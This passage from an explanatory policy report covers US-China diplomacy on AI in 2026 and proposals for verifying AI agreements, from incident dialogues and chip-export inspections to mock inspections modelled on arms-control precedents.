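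Some Chinese scholars favor verification by technical means. Dong Ting writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a center at Tsinghua University, that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This is close to the argument for monitoring with instruments. The Chinese government has not adopted this view as a negotiating position.

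### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the time, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

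When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out the American aims. He expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, public statements still didn't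 specify who would staff the channel for incident alerts or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even with a well-staffed channel, governments could share only what they knew. The Delo commentary notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents. China's government would also have to learn of them from its own companies before it could share them.

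The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, so an inspector wouldn't know what to look for.

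Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government has published a way to verify any of these commitments, and none of the announcements mentions inspectors. The next chance may come in December, when officials expect a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami.

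The choice between rival and international inspectors could divide the United States and China. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A new inspectorate with dozens of member states would fit that description, but a deal between two presidents might not. China has pressed for a larger forum. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, though its announced purpose did not include inspections. If the United States wanted only bilateral inspections and China wanted only a global body, each could support verification in principle but reject the other's version.

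American and Chinese scholars have gone further than their governments. Shih and colleagues published their paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The 12 contributors include Wang Dong of Peking University, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and call for research on tools that both sides could trust. They also say that public authorities and industry would have to help find arrangements both countries could accept. Americans and Chinese were at least able to write a common account of the problem, though neither government has endorsed it.

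### Steps short of resident inspectors

Most current proposals would prepare for verification without sending foreigners into an AI company. They run from talks between officials to checks inside data centers:

- Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, published a menu of options in April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, that included an official dialogue on military uses of AI.
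- The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement after the September dialogue, one of several steps it proposed to win time for work on controlling AI.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favors what he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). The phrase suggests that each country would make its own companies safer alongside the other, without a binding deal.
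- The think tank IAPS proposes regular meetings of officials, technical experts and company representatives, with a joint review after an incident, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.
- Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress want the US government to speed up work on verification technology and prepare the diplomacy now, so that an agreement is possible later. Their reasons are in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.
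- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would send inspectors to foreign data centers to compare the serial numbers of exported American chips with the numbers reported to the Commerce Department.

The parallel approach looks the easiest, because both governments already control their own companies to some degree. Mark MacCarthy argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Washington has created a de facto licensing system by using export controls to decide who may use new American models, and that China is moving toward something similar. Each government could share its regulators' findings with the other. But neither could check the other's reports, so the exchange would build contacts more than assurance.

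IAPS would model its meetings on a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss incidents at sea. But China canceled those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If an AI dialogue also stopped during a crisis, the two sides would be unable to use it when an unexplained incident was most likely to cause alarm.

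Checks on exported chips are the only proposal on the list that would put inspectors into working data centers, and such checks have already been the target of alleged fraud. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers in place of machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

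Reciprocal visits, trial inspections and joint exercises would come closer to actual inspections, and arms control offers precedents for all three. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because of doubts about verification. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and the next month American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side learned how the other's instruments behaved at its own test site. Negotiators finished new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

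In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near the Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about whether such monitoring was possible. The joint November paper could be followed by a similar experiment with AI, for instance one in which one of its two teams runs a declared job on a small cluster and the other tries to verify it.

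While the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, governments sent mock inspectors into plants in their own countries, and companies learned which documents they could show and which questions they couldn't answer without revealing too much. A government could run a similar trial at an AI data center without any foreign government's permission. The United States, for example, could have specialists from its national laboratories play Chinese inspectors at an American data center and see how much of the site's work they could reconstruct from what they were shown. This would provide some evidence about how well secrets can be protected during inspections. It would also show how far inspectors are from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose top level includes short-notice inspections and is meant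 to catch a host that lies. Brundage and colleagues consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

Reciprocal visits have a worse record where the technology has both civilian and military uses. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's civilian biological sites to settle suspicions about a Soviet germ weapons program that had continued in secret for two decades. Western experts toured Russian plants, and Russian experts toured sites in the United States, including some that belonged to Pfizer. Russia never opened the military laboratories that worried the other two most, and the visits stopped within a few years without settling anything. The visitors had no agreed list of what would count as evidence, so each side could keep its original view whatever it saw.

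American and Chinese officials could avoid that mistake by starting with a question that has a definite answer. Each could invite the other to one data hall of older chips, hand over a register with a few deliberate errors, and see whether the visitors found them. The hosts would learn how foreign inspectors behave on site, and the visitors would learn how often a practiced team misses a false entry. The test would work in a hall with no customer data or current models.
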